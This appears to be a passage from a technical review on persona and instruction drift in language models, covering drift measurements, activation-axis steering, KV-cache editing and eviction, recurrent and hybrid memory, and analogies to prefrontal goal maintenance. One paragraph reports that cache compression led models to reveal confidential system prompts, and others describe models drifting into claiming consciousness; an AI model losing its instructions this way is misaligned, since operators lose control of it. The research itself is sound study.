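So a prompted persona fades towards the assistant, while the default persona drifts away from it. Dilution could contribute to the fading, because a prompted persona does depend on an instruction in the context. The text already written could also explain why the two kinds of dialogue differ. Each interview answer adds more text in the character's voice, but a shortbread recipe may read much the same in any persona. The study had no neutral text of the same length as a control, so it can't separate these causes.

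*Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested whether restating a persona reduces drift. Four models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Judges rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Over 28 turns without reminders of the persona, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Some of this decline may not be drift, since a student who has already described being distracted in class has less reason to mention it again.

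Repeating the full persona slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. These results probably understate what a permanent reminder could do, because the repeated text stayed in the context for only one reply, while each rating covered two of the student's replies. Dilution could therefore still be the only cause of the drift, even though repeating the full text just before a reply did not restore the persona completely.

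In a third method, a monitoring model compared the student's recent behaviour with the first ratings and wrote an instruction about which symptoms to show more or less. This slowed the decline by 87%. But the monitor based its instructions on the same scale that the judges used, so the result doesn't show that specific reminders are that much better at maintaining a persona.

### The same length with different content

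*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison of how content and length affect drift. The researchers collected 57 long sessions of people working with AI agents, mostly on software. At various points they copied the context and added a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" They also asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. Because the two contexts have the same length, length alone can't explain the gap.

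In one long session, the gap was at least 0.3 points in 17 of 23 models, though most of them were continuing a transcript that a different model had produced. The gap also appeared early. These are the results for four Claude models after different numbers of agent steps:

| Agent steps | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
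| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Three of the models had drifted by step 25 and changed little afterwards, while Opus 4.1 never drifted. When Sonnet 5 was tested across all 57 sessions, the gap was also present at the first measurement and then shrank slightly. Ding and colleagues mostly showed the model a fixed-size window of each session, which would hide any effect of a growing context. When they used the full context, they still found no clear increase, but the estimate was imprecise.

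The gap didn't depend on the details of a session either. A shuffled session or one from an unrelated project had about the same effect as the real one. Summarising the context to save space, which coding tools do automatically, didn't reliably reset the persona.

This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models close to the assistant, but they measured activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask the model about itself. Ding and colleagues' scale also counts a plain statement of preference as drift, which is much milder than encouraging a delusion. Because they asked the same final question in both conditions, their results show that earlier content can matter even when the latest message doesn't change.

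The size of the effect is uncertain. For Sonnet 5, the average gap was 0.17 with the main judge but ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges. Newer models also differ widely, with gaps of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6.

In one test, which needed no judge, the prompt ended with an instruction to give a single command with no introduction or formatting. Four older Claude models obeyed 18 to 53 percentage points less often after a real session than after filler. The instruction can't have faded over thousands of tokens, because it was at the very end of the prompt. The models were presumably continuing the style of the session.

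A short exchange reminding Sonnet 5 that it was an AI without preferences raised its average score from 1.54 to 2.91. After exchanges of the same form on other topics, the average was at most 2.16. But the reminder practically supplied the right answer to a question about a favourite language, so the higher score is weak evidence that the reminder restored the persona more generally.

### Do models have their own end points?

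Drift depends on the model as well as the topic. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation tended to end in a style characteristic of that model, which they call an attractor. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's style, though not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily.

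One of their measures of separation can't support this conclusion. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final responses by the spread of one model's responses, and they interpret any value above 1 as separation. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the spreads and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ the averages, the score equals

$$S = 1 + \frac{W_B}{W_A} + \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}$$

which is above 1 even if the averages are identical. The better evidence is that repeated debates ended in similar places, and that the pattern remained when the models had no assigned side. The study also subtracted each topic's average before comparing the models, so it can't show whether topic or model matters more. And it measured the style of the text, not activations.

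### When a direction changes its meaning

Tracking a persona along an axis assumes that the axis means the same thing throughout a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that this can fail for other directions. In Gemma 3 27B, they trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions, then applied it at different points in a conversation. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, the margin is

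$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{\text{true}}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{\text{false}})\big]$$

A negative margin means the probe ranks the false answers as truer than the true ones. The margin became negative within a few turns in a conversation where the model claimed to be conscious, and in another where it claimed spiritual powers. The reversal affected only questions related to the conversation. The margin for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

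The conversation's content again mattered more than its length. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the margin swung back and forth as the model switched sides. Science-fiction stories, clearly presented as fiction, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the direction follows the role the model is currently playing. In a separate experiment, steering along a direction sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

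They didn't test the Assistant Axis, but the result is a reason to be cautious about it, because Lu and colleagues built the axis from short exchanges and saw strong drift in conversations about AI consciousness. A low position on the axis late in such a conversation may not mean what it meant at the start.

Ding and colleagues tested the Assistant Axis in Qwen 3 32B. After a coding session had moved the model away from the assistant, they added the axis back at one layer. The model's position on the axis recovered, but its answers didn't become more assistant-like, and the average score fell by 0.24. This shows that a normal reading on the axis doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. It isn't a failed replication of activation capping, because capping needed several layers.

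### How a persona survives from one reply to the next

Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation from Lu and colleagues in which the model gradually starts speaking as a conscious being. In the first, they capped activations only while the model was writing. The model's own tokens stayed near the assistant end of the axis, but the user's tokens were in almost the same positions as without capping. They conclude that while the model reads, it uses the axis to represent the user and doesn't keep its own persona active. If so, it has to rebuild the persona for each reply.

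In the second experiment, they left the text unchanged and edited the key-value cache, shifting the stored vectors for the model's earlier replies towards the assistant persona. Before the edit, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten of its answers to "who are you?". After the edit, it called itself a language model in all ten. On 12 other questions, its average score for speaking as a conscious being fell from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9.

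The words were identical, so the difference must have come from the cached vectors. This is good evidence that relay can carry a persona across the user's turns, at least in this conversation. But shifting the cache is a form of steering, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the persona the model normally takes from those vectors and how much it infers again from the text.

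## Do recurrent and state-space models hold instructions differently?

Beckmann and Butlin could change Qwen's persona by editing cached vectors because a transformer reads those vectors again for every token it writes. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and uses it to update an internal state of fixed size, without keeping vectors for earlier tokens. If such a network was told to answer in French and still does at token 5,000, either its state has retained the instruction through thousands of updates or it is continuing in French because the text it has already written is in French.

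In the simplest case, the state is a single number, $h_t$, and the update is

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + b\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $a$ is the fraction of the old state that is kept, and $b$ scales the new input. Whatever the instruction added to the state is multiplied by $a$ at each later token, so a fraction $a^n$ remains after $n$ tokens. After 5,000 tokens, about 0.7% remains if $a$ is 0.999, and about 61% if $a$ is 0.9999.

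Over long texts, this fading is much faster than the power law that Xiang found in transformers. With an exponent of 0.6, doubling the length of the text leaves about two thirds of the prompt's offset. In a recurrent state with $a = 0.999$, going from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens leaves less than 1% of what remained at 5,000.

### How a gate can protect an instruction

A fixed $a$ treats every token alike. State-space models such as Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, compute $a$ and $b$ from the current token instead. As Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, explain, a step size $\Delta_t$ determines how strongly new input updates the state. For one entry of the state, in simplified form,

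$$a_t = e^{-\lambda\Delta_t}, \qquad b_t = \Delta_t B_t$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number fixed by training, and $\Delta_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the token. The fraction of the instruction's trace that remains after $n$ tokens is then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} a_t = e^{-\lambda(\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_n)}$$

How much of an instruction remains in the state therefore depends on the sum of the step sizes, and the number of tokens matters only through that sum. With $\lambda = 1$ and a step of 0.001 at each of 5,000 tokens, the sum is 5 and 0.7% remains. A single token with a step of 5 would cause the same decay. If the model takes a large step at "answer only in French" and tiny steps afterwards, the instruction can last almost indefinitely.

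But a tiny step also makes $b_t$ tiny, so an entry that protects the instruction records almost nothing else. Some entries could hold the instruction while others record later text, but the number of entries is fixed. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters using Mamba-2, a later version of the design. From the dimensions they give, its whole state contains about 59 million numbers. The transformer they trained for comparison adds about 262,000 numbers to its cache for every token, so its cache becomes larger than the Mamba-2 state after 224 tokens.

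Switching off forgetting doesn't remove the need to choose. Linear attention, a recurrent design that Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, use as their starting point, in effect sets $a$ to 1 and adds each new token to a running total:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)^{\top} v_t, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)^{\top}, \qquad y_t = \frac{\phi(q_t)\,s_t}{\phi(q_t)\,z_t}$$

The function $\phi$ turns keys and queries into feature vectors whose products approximate the exponentials in the softmax. The state consists of $s_t$ and $z_t$, and $y_t$ is what the model reads from it. The state doesn't decay, but every token is added to it, so later tokens dilute the instruction much as they do in a transformer. The state also has limited capacity. If the feature vectors have 64 entries, at most 64 of them can be perpendicular to one another, and beyond that point reading one item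 also retrieves parts of others.

### Copying and looking things up

The clearest demonstration of the limit is copying. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove that if a model's state can take $|S|$ different values, and it has to repeat a random string of $L$ letters from an alphabet of $D$, then

$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

A model with a fixed 10-bit state can distinguish at most 1,024 inputs. There are 17,576 three-letter strings, so it can reproduce at most 6% of them correctly. A transformer avoids this limit because its cache grows with the text.

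In practice, states are large enough that the bound seldom matters for short texts. Jelassi and colleagues note that 1,000 32-bit numbers could store at least 2,000 tokens. A model still has to learn to use that capacity, and their experiments suggest that this is hard for recurrent models. When they trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, the best recurrent models needed 100 times as many examples as transformers. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the test strings exceeded that length, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually.

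Pretrained models showed the same gap. Given a name and a phone book with about 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia transformer (410 million parameters) found the number more often than the largest Mamba (2.8 billion). The Mamba models were generally slightly better than Pythia at predicting ordinary text, so overall quality doesn't explain the gap.

Waleffe and colleagues repeated the phone-book test with their 8B models, which they had trained on the same data. The transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the length it was trained on, while Mamba and Mamba-2 began to fail at about 500 tokens. Their wrong answers usually had several digits right and in the right places, which the researchers call fuzzy memory. Fuzzy memory might be good enough for following "answer only in French", since there are few alternatives to confuse it with. It would work much less well for following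 an instruction to end every reply with an exact phrase.

### What if the instruction comes first?

An instruction at the start of a prompt tells the model what to keep, whereas in a phone-book lookup the model learns which entry it needs only after reading them all. Jelassi and colleagues tested both orders by asking models to find a short sequence in a longer string and output the letters that followed it. When the sequence came after the string, recurrent models failed on strings longer than those in training. When it came first, they generalised perfectly and beat most of the transformers, because they could write the sequence into their state and ignore everything that didn't match.

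That is the most encouraging result for recurrent models and standing instructions, but these models had been trained on the task. When Waleffe and colleagues similarly named the person before showing the phone book to their pretrained models, Mamba and Mamba-2 improved but still began to fail before 4,096 tokens. A gate can protect an early item only if the model has learned in training which items to keep. Waleffe and colleagues expect that fine-tuning on the phone-book task would help. Instruction tuning might do the same for system prompts.

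More generally, Arora and colleagues point out that a recurrent model comparing two lists must store the first before it reads the second, so it needs less memory when the shorter list comes first. When a prompt is badly ordered, they repeat all of it, so that the model has already processed the question before the second reading. This raised scores by an average of 11 points across 16 recurrent models and six tasks.

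The gain is a poor measure of how much the recurrent models had been forgetting, though, because repetition lets the document's tokens draw on the question, which helps any model that reads from left to right. In one comparison of models with 1.3 billion parameters, repetition raised Mamba's average from 34.7 to 46.5, a gain of 11.8 points. It raised a transformer's from 47.8 to 57.8, a gain of 10, even though the transformer had forgotten nothing. The prompts were also short, at most about 1,000 tokens before repetition.

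### Hybrid models

These results from 2024 helped strengthen the argument for hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers. Waleffe and colleagues trained a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 feed-forward layers and only four attention layers. It beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 points on 12 standard tasks, and a version they adapted for long texts answered phone-book questions perfectly in books of more than 150,000 tokens.

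*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) suggests that hybrids need so little attention because only a small subset of heads retrieves information from the context. In a list of items and prices, some of these heads gather each line's content into the line break at its end, and others pick out the right line break when the model needs an answer. State-space layers can imitate this process, but *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) finds that its flaws are more pronounced in those layers.

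In trained hybrids, exact recall seems to depend entirely on the attention layers. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) tested whether two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6 could find a fact hidden in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. With all attention heads switched off, accuracy was zero, and repeating the prompt didn't help. Keeping about 15% of the heads was enough for nearly perfect retrieval in Jamba. Pure Mamba models can recall facts from short texts, so the recurrent layers in these hybrids may not be incapable of recall. More likely, they never learned it because attention was available during training.

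One of their tests, on RecurrentGemma-2B, bears directly on relay. The model normally scored 50.3%, but it scored 3.7% when it could not attend to the hidden fact while writing its answer, even though its recurrent and attention layers had both read the fact normally beforehand. Neither the recurrent state nor the later tokens had kept a usable copy. When attention to the fact was blocked only during the first reading, the score rose to 63%. A simple instruction might survive better than an exact fact, but the experiment didn't test this.

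The range of the attention layers also matters. In RecurrentGemma they reach back only 2,048 tokens, so at token 5,000 they can't access the opening instruction directly, and the model depends on its recurrent state and on later tokens. Jamba's attention covers the whole text, so it can still access the instruction.

More recent work finds a larger role for the recurrent layers. *Priming* (2026) converted pretrained transformers into hybrids with 8 billion parameters. On a set of long-context tests, the hybrids with state-space layers scored at least a relative 5.5% higher than one that had attention to only recent tokens in their place. The recurrent state was evidently carrying useful information from earlier tokens.

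The usual ranking sometimes reverses. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) took models that generate a block of tokens at a time, trained them on texts of 1,024 tokens, and then hid facts in longer texts.

| Length of text in tokens | Attention | Hybrid | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 12% | 53% | 76% |
| 16,000 | 0% | not given here | 22% |

All three had retrieved the facts almost perfectly at the training length. Recall probably collapsed because the attention layers had to process positions that didn't occur in training, whereas Mamba's state doesn't record positions. A model with a complete cache can therefore still have poor recall if it can't read the cache properly at lengths it wasn't trained on.

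### Task vectors and steering in recurrent models

Recurrent models may represent tasks in a similar way to transformers. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, applied Todd and colleagues' function-vector method to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, treating the parts of a state-space layer as attention heads. Adding the vectors helped Mamba as well as the transformers. In two hybrid models, the effect came mainly from the attention layers. Adding the vectors had little effect on Mamba-2, although disabling the same heads hurt it about as much as it hurt other models. Wang and colleagues suggest that Mamba-2's heads are too small for any one to capture a task, whereas Mamba has a single large head per layer. All the vectors came from worked examples, so the results may not apply to written instructions.

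In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the experiment closest to the French example. They recorded the state of RWKV-v5, a recurrent model with 7 billion parameters, after "Use French" and after "Write in English". They then added half the difference between the two states to the model's state once, just before it answered a request for a story about dogs, and it told the story in French. Stolfo and colleagues had to add their format vectors at every token, but a change to a recurrent state can carry over to later tokens without being repeated.

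It is unclear whether the edited state kept the story in French, because the text alone could have done so after the first few words. Paulo and colleagues show one such story and don't report how often the method worked. A better test would follow the edited and unedited states through the same fixed text, as Xiang did with prompts, and measure how long the difference lasts.

Mohan and colleagues report that amplifying part of one layer in a small Mamba model improved its IFEval score by 17.5%. But in a separate comparison, they report 72.5% both with and without this steering. They describe that score as accuracy in predicting the next token, which isn't the same as obeying an instruction. Their long-context tests used at most 1,000 tokens.

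There seem to be no direct tests of instruction drift in recurrent or hybrid models. The recall studies show what these models can look up, and the steering studies show that their activations can influence a short answer. Neither shows how long a model told to answer in French would keep doing so as the conversation moved to other topics.

### When a transformer loses part of its cache

A transformer can also lose an instruction if the software trims its cache to save memory. The usual method, eviction, scores each cache entry, often by how much attention it has received, and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. *KV-Rescue* (2026) notes that the model can't read an evicted entry again unless the software recomputes or retrieves it. That makes eviction riskier for instructions than dilution, because an entry that seems useless now may matter later. *AvoKV-E* (2026) adds that an entry that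 receives little attention can still carry important content.

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using prompts from IFEval. Some kinds of instruction failed much sooner than others as the methods removed more of the cache. When a prompt contained several instructions, Llama almost always wrote in the required language at low compression, but it quickly got worse at this as compression increased.

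They then gave the models system prompts with two parts, an order not to reveal the prompt and another instruction, such as a format rule. Most compression methods kept more of the second part, so the models still followed the format rule but started to reveal their prompts when a user asked. At very high compression they revealed less again, because too little of the prompt was left to repeat. Reversing the two parts made the models neglect the format rule at much lower compression. One method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so it favours whatever comes last.

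Removing equal shares of both parts isn't enough, since a method can still discard the wrong words. K-Norm came closest to equal shares but did badly at both tasks. Protecting chosen keywords and balancing the evictions between instructions both helped. Chen and colleagues compressed only the prompt, before the model answered, so their results show the effect of damaging a trace at the start, not how it erodes during a conversation.

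The obvious way to protect a system prompt is never to evict it. A 200-token prompt takes up only 5% of a 4,000-token cache. *Random Attention* (2026) discusses methods that keep the prompt and a window of recent tokens and drop everything in between. Other methods are designed to estimate importance more precisely. *MemDecay* (2026) lets different regions of the prompt lose priority at different rates, and Çakar (2026), in *State Space Attention*, trains the model to choose what to keep. Çakar's small models still performed worse than full attention, most of all on RULER, a set of long-context tests.

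Instructions that arrive during a conversation are harder to protect. *PACE* (2026) tested Mistral-7B in long working sessions where later code had to use names defined earlier. The model passed only 2 of 75 checks with SnapKV, an eviction method that ranks tokens by how much attention they get from the end of the current prompt. The model wrote valid Python but invented the names. SnapKV had discarded the definitions during an unrelated step, before any request needed them.

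Keeping the definitions in the cache solved only part of the problem. At a distance of 2,000 tokens, the model recalled 100% of the facts and passed 72% of the checks. At 25,000 tokens, it recalled 91% and passed 40%. These results come from five sessions per distance with one older model, but they distinguish failures of recall from failures of compliance, which can't be done with a compliance score alone.

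### Overwritten or unused

A transformer with a complete cache may fail to use an instruction even though it keeps the trace, while a recurrent model has to carry the trace forward and may overwrite it. One way to tell these failures apart is to ask a model that has slipped into English what language it was told to use. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) found that GPT-4o could reproduce earlier instructions with high accuracy even when it failed to follow them, so the information was still available to it. A recurrent model that had overwritten its instruction would fail both to follow it and to report it, unless the earlier text revealed what it was.

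Boosting attention to an instruction can help a transformer follow it, because the instruction's keys and values are still available. In a purely recurrent model, no later adjustment can recover what the state has lost, so someone has to state the instruction again. Hybrid models that can attend to the whole text can look the instruction up, but like transformers, they may still give it too little weight.

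## Is this like the way the prefrontal cortex maintains goals?

Neuroscientists have long thought that the brain maintains a goal in much the same way that a recurrent network has to carry an instruction forward in its state. On the classic account, neurons in the prefrontal cortex keep firing for as long as the goal matters. A transformer instead looks up its instruction in the cache at every token. But newer recordings suggest that prefrontal neurons can stop representing a goal and start again when the animal needs it, which seems more like what a transformer does.

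### Neurons that keep firing

The first evidence for the classic account came from delayed-response tasks, in which an animal sees a cue, waits a few seconds after it disappears, and then acts on it. In *Neuron activity related to short-term memory*, Fuster and Alexander (1971) recorded neurons in monkeys during such a task. Most cells fired faster during the cue or just after it, but some stayed above their usual rate throughout the delay.

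Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic tied this persistent activity more closely to memory in 1989. Their monkeys had to remember where a target had appeared and then look there after a delay of 3 or 6 seconds. Curtis and Sprague (2021) recount in *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back* that a neuron typically kept firing for only one or two of the possible positions. The firing lasted for the whole delay and was weaker before the monkeys made mistakes.

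The usual explanation is that neurons with similar preferences excite one another. In the simplest version, their firing rate $r$ follows

$$\tau\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + w\,r + I$$

where $I$ is the input from the cue, $w$ is the strength of the feedback and $\tau$ is how quickly the firing would fade without it. When the cue disappears, $I$ becomes zero and the firing fades with a time constant of $\tau/(1-w)$. If $\tau$ is 0.1 seconds, that is 1 second for $w = 0.9$ and 10 seconds for $w = 0.99$. More realistic models add inhibition between neurons that prefer different locations, which keeps the activity from spreading.

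The finding in monkeys only partly applies to people. When people remember a single location, brain scans show lasting activity in the precentral sulcus, further back in the frontal cortex than the area that corresponds to the monkeys' recording site. Curtis and Sprague found that damage to that area didn't impair memory for locations if it spared the precentral sulcus. These results concern simple spatial memory, so they don't show where people keep goals and rules.

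### From memory to control

In *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, Miller and Cohen (2001) use persistent firing to explain how goals guide behaviour. They propose that the prefrontal cortex sustains patterns of activity that represent a goal and the means to achieve it, a process they call active maintenance. These patterns send bias signals to other parts of the brain, favouring the pathways that serve the goal.

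Their example is a visitor to England, who has to look right before crossing the road despite a habit of looking left. The visitor may cross a few streets correctly while the prefrontal activity for "I am in England" lasts. If it subsides, the habit is likely to return. A model that starts in French and slips back into English fails in a similar way.

The Stroop task shows how the bias works. Reading words is a stronger habit than naming colours. Suppose the word pathway supports its response with a strength of 3, and the colour pathway supports a competing response with a strength of 2. The person would then read the word. If the goal "name the colour" adds 2 to the colour pathway, its strength rises to 4 and the person names the colour instead. Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to a railway switch operator because, in their account, it directs activity along the colour pathway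 but doesn't name the colour itself.

In Miller and Cohen's account, the goal also suppresses the habit indirectly. It supports the competing pathway, and local competition between the responses then suppresses the habit. People would therefore also control a habit by strengthening its competitor. This weakens the contrast Patel drew in discussing the Stroop failures of language models, where transformers supposedly lack a goal's power to shut out a habit.

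For such a system to work, the prefrontal activity has to survive distraction. In one experiment that Miller and Cohen describe, monkeys saw a picture, then several others, and had to respond only when the first one returned. Prefrontal neurons kept up their activity for the first picture while the others appeared, but neurons in a visual area did not. Prefrontal activity can also represent rules. When monkeys switched among three rules that used the same cues and responses, the current rule affected the firing of over half the neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

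A goal that could never change would be useless, so the prefrontal cortex also needs a way to update its goals. Miller and Cohen suggest that bursts of dopamine open a gate that lets new information into the region. Damage there can leave some patients following an old rule after it has changed, and others too easily distracted.

People with frontal damage may also ignore part of a task even though they understand its rules. John Duncan and colleagues called this goal neglect in 1996. Healthy people show it too, and it becomes more common as tasks get more complex. GPT-4o is at least superficially similar in that it could reproduce instructions it had failed to follow.

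Reminders can help in both cases. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, who set out for one place and often ended up somewhere more familiar. They did better when someone frequently reminded them of the goal or asked them to rehearse it aloud. An uninformative warning didn't help, so the content of the reminder mattered.

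### Memory without firing

In 2008, Mongillo and colleagues proposed that the connections between neurons could hold a memory through a delay without persistent firing. When a group of neurons fires, calcium builds up where they connect to others and temporarily strengthens those connections. The neurons can then fall silent, and a later input can make them fire again. Stokes developed the idea in 2015, and researchers now call it activity-silent memory.

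The most relevant recordings are in *Cycles of goal silencing and reactivation underlie complex problem-solving* (Watanabe, Kadohisa and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained two monkeys to find rewards at one or two of five places on a touchscreen. In the first cycle of each problem, the monkeys searched by touching one place per trial. In the next three cycles, they had to return to the rewarded places from memory. On every trial, the monkey had to wait 1.2 to 2 seconds before reaching for the screen. The researchers recorded 498 neurons in the prefrontal cortex and 569 in the posterior parietal cortex, a region further back that is also active during such tasks.

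In problems with one target, the neurons' information about its location faded soon after the reward. It rose sharply at the start of the next trial, then declined within about half a second. Nothing on the screen showed which place was right, so the monkeys must have retrieved the target's location from memory. The rise was largest when a monkey first returned to a target. In the prefrontal cortex, it shrank over the following cycles, which fits Miller and Cohen's view that practice reduces the need for prefrontal control.

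A weak signal could still have carried the location across the gap in the same pattern of firing. To check, Watanabe and colleagues trained a classifier to read the location from the neurons at the end of one trial and tested it at the start of the next, where it failed. The neurons represented the same place at both times, but in unrelated patterns.

They then gave a third monkey a version of this task and the classic task, which has a single delay, while recording 180 prefrontal neurons. In the classic task, the neurons represented the location throughout the delay. In the longer task, they lost it between trials. When they represented the location again, their pattern partly matched the one from the classic task and lasted through the wait. So, depending on the task, the same neurons can hold a location by firing, or stop representing it and recover it later.

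"Silent" may be too strong a word. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a silent memory from one too faint to detect, and that another region, such as the medial temporal lobe, may have kept the location active. They also found an exception in problems with two targets. Once a monkey had collected the first reward, prefrontal neurons represented the second target in a stable pattern until the monkey began to reach for it on the next trial, so the gap between trials evidently didn't make the memory silent. The neurons may have kept the second target active because the monkey needed it next.

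The study also tested memory for reward locations, which changed with every problem. The rule, to search and then return, stayed the same, and the monkeys had learned it over extensive training. A standing instruction is more like that rule than like a reward location, but the experiment doesn't show whether the rule was active between trials.

### The case for persistent firing

Supporters of persistent firing argue that earlier experiments missed it because they recorded too few neurons at once. No single neuron has to fire throughout a delay if others fire while it pauses. Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, using probes that record many neurons at once. They recorded 2,297 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys that had to remember a location for three seconds.

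In one example trial, almost no individual neuron fired persistently, but the combined activity of 253 recorded units was above its starting level in 57 of 60 successive time bins. This was true only for a location that the recording site favoured. For another location at the same site, activity was elevated in only one bin, so an experimenter who tested the wrong location could easily conclude that the neurons were silent.

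Mozumder and colleagues also checked whether the neurons all paused together. They pooled the spikes of at least five neurons with the same preferred location and measured the longest gap between spikes in each pool. If the neurons often paused together, even very active pools would have long gaps. They compared the real recordings with artificial ones that mixed neurons from different trials, which would break up any shared pauses. The real pools showed no sign of shared pauses beyond chance. If anything, their firing was more evenly spread over the delay.

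At times, however, a classifier could no longer read the remembered location confidently, even though the neurons were still firing. During these "off states", the difference between a prefrontal neuron's baseline and its response to its preferred location shrank by 78%. Off states tended to coincide in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, and they were associated with errors. Mozumder and colleagues accept that changes in synapses may help a memory survive off states, though less effectively than firing does.

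The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Mozumder and colleagues' monkeys only had to remember one location for three seconds, whereas Watanabe and colleagues' monkeys had to finish one trial, start another and return to a location they had used before. Firing may keep a memory available for immediate use, while some form of storage that involves less firing keeps it for later. Li, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Alterations of neural activity in the prefrontal cortex associated with deficits in working memory performance*, likewise treat working memory as a combination of several mechanisms.

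An instruction at the start of a long conversation is more like the second situation, because the model has to do many other things before the instruction matters again, or while it matters only in the background.

### Can a transformer learn to gate its memory?

Theories of prefrontal memory usually include two gates. An input gate controls what enters memory and where it goes, and an output gate controls which memory guides the next action. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks* (Traylor, Merullo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a transformer learns similar gating without built-in gates.

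Researchers adapted a test that psychologists use to study gating in people. The model reads a series of entries, each containing the command "store" or "ignore", one of two registers, and a symbol. For each entry, the model has to output whether the symbol matches the one already in that register. If the command is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. So after "store, register 0, symbol 4", the right answer to "ignore, register 0, symbol 5" is "different", and register 0 still contains symbol 4.

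The transformer had two attention-only layers with two heads each. After training, it answered every test question correctly. Its first layer gathered each entry into the vector at the symbol's position. Its second layer attended to the entry that had last written to the relevant register.

Patching showed how the model did this. When the researchers changed "store" to "ignore" in an earlier entry, but let the change affect only the second layer's keys, attention moved away from that entry and the answer changed accordingly, so the keys acted as an input gate. When they changed the register name only in the query, the model looked up the other register instead, so the query acted as an output gate.

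Not every transformer learned to do this. Of 20 more models trained from different random starting points, 5 answered every question correctly and the other 15 scored at least 94%. The perfect models usually did better on the patching tests, and some of the others did very badly. Evidently, a transformer can do well on the task without clean gates. Traylor and colleagues didn't test longer sequences, new symbols or more than two registers, so these gates might fail in conditions that differ from training.

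The comparison with an input gate is also limited because a closed gate in the brain keeps information out of memory, whereas the transformer still puts ignored entries in its cache. Later queries give those entries almost no attention (0.4%, compared with 87% for stored entries). The old contents of a register also stay in the cache after something replaces them. The model behaves as if it had updated its memory, but it has only changed which entry it reads.

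### A closer match outside the prefrontal cortex?

Neuroscientists have also proposed that the brain has keys and values of its own. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, suggest that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores keys that help to find a memory, while the neocortex stores its content. In the simplest form of their model, each new memory $n$ changes a matrix of connection strengths:

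$$\Delta M \propto k_n^{\top} v_n, \qquad \hat v = qM \propto \sum_n (q \cdot k_n)\, v_n$$

The first equation strengthens the connections between neurons that represent the key and neurons that represent the value. The second retrieves a mixture of values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query $q$. Passing the matches through a softmax gives a transformer's attention formula.

Without the softmax, all memories can share one matrix of fixed size, as in the linear attention of some recurrent models, but the softmax requires separate access to every key. Gershman and colleagues discuss several ways neurons might provide this access, and they say a biologically plausible implementation is still an open question.

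They also argue that forgetting is mostly a failure to find memories that still exist. In a study they cite, people who had learned where words appeared became less likely to recall the locations over time, but the locations they did recall were as precise as before. A neglected instruction in a complete cache is similar, because its stored vectors don't degrade however rarely the model attends to them.

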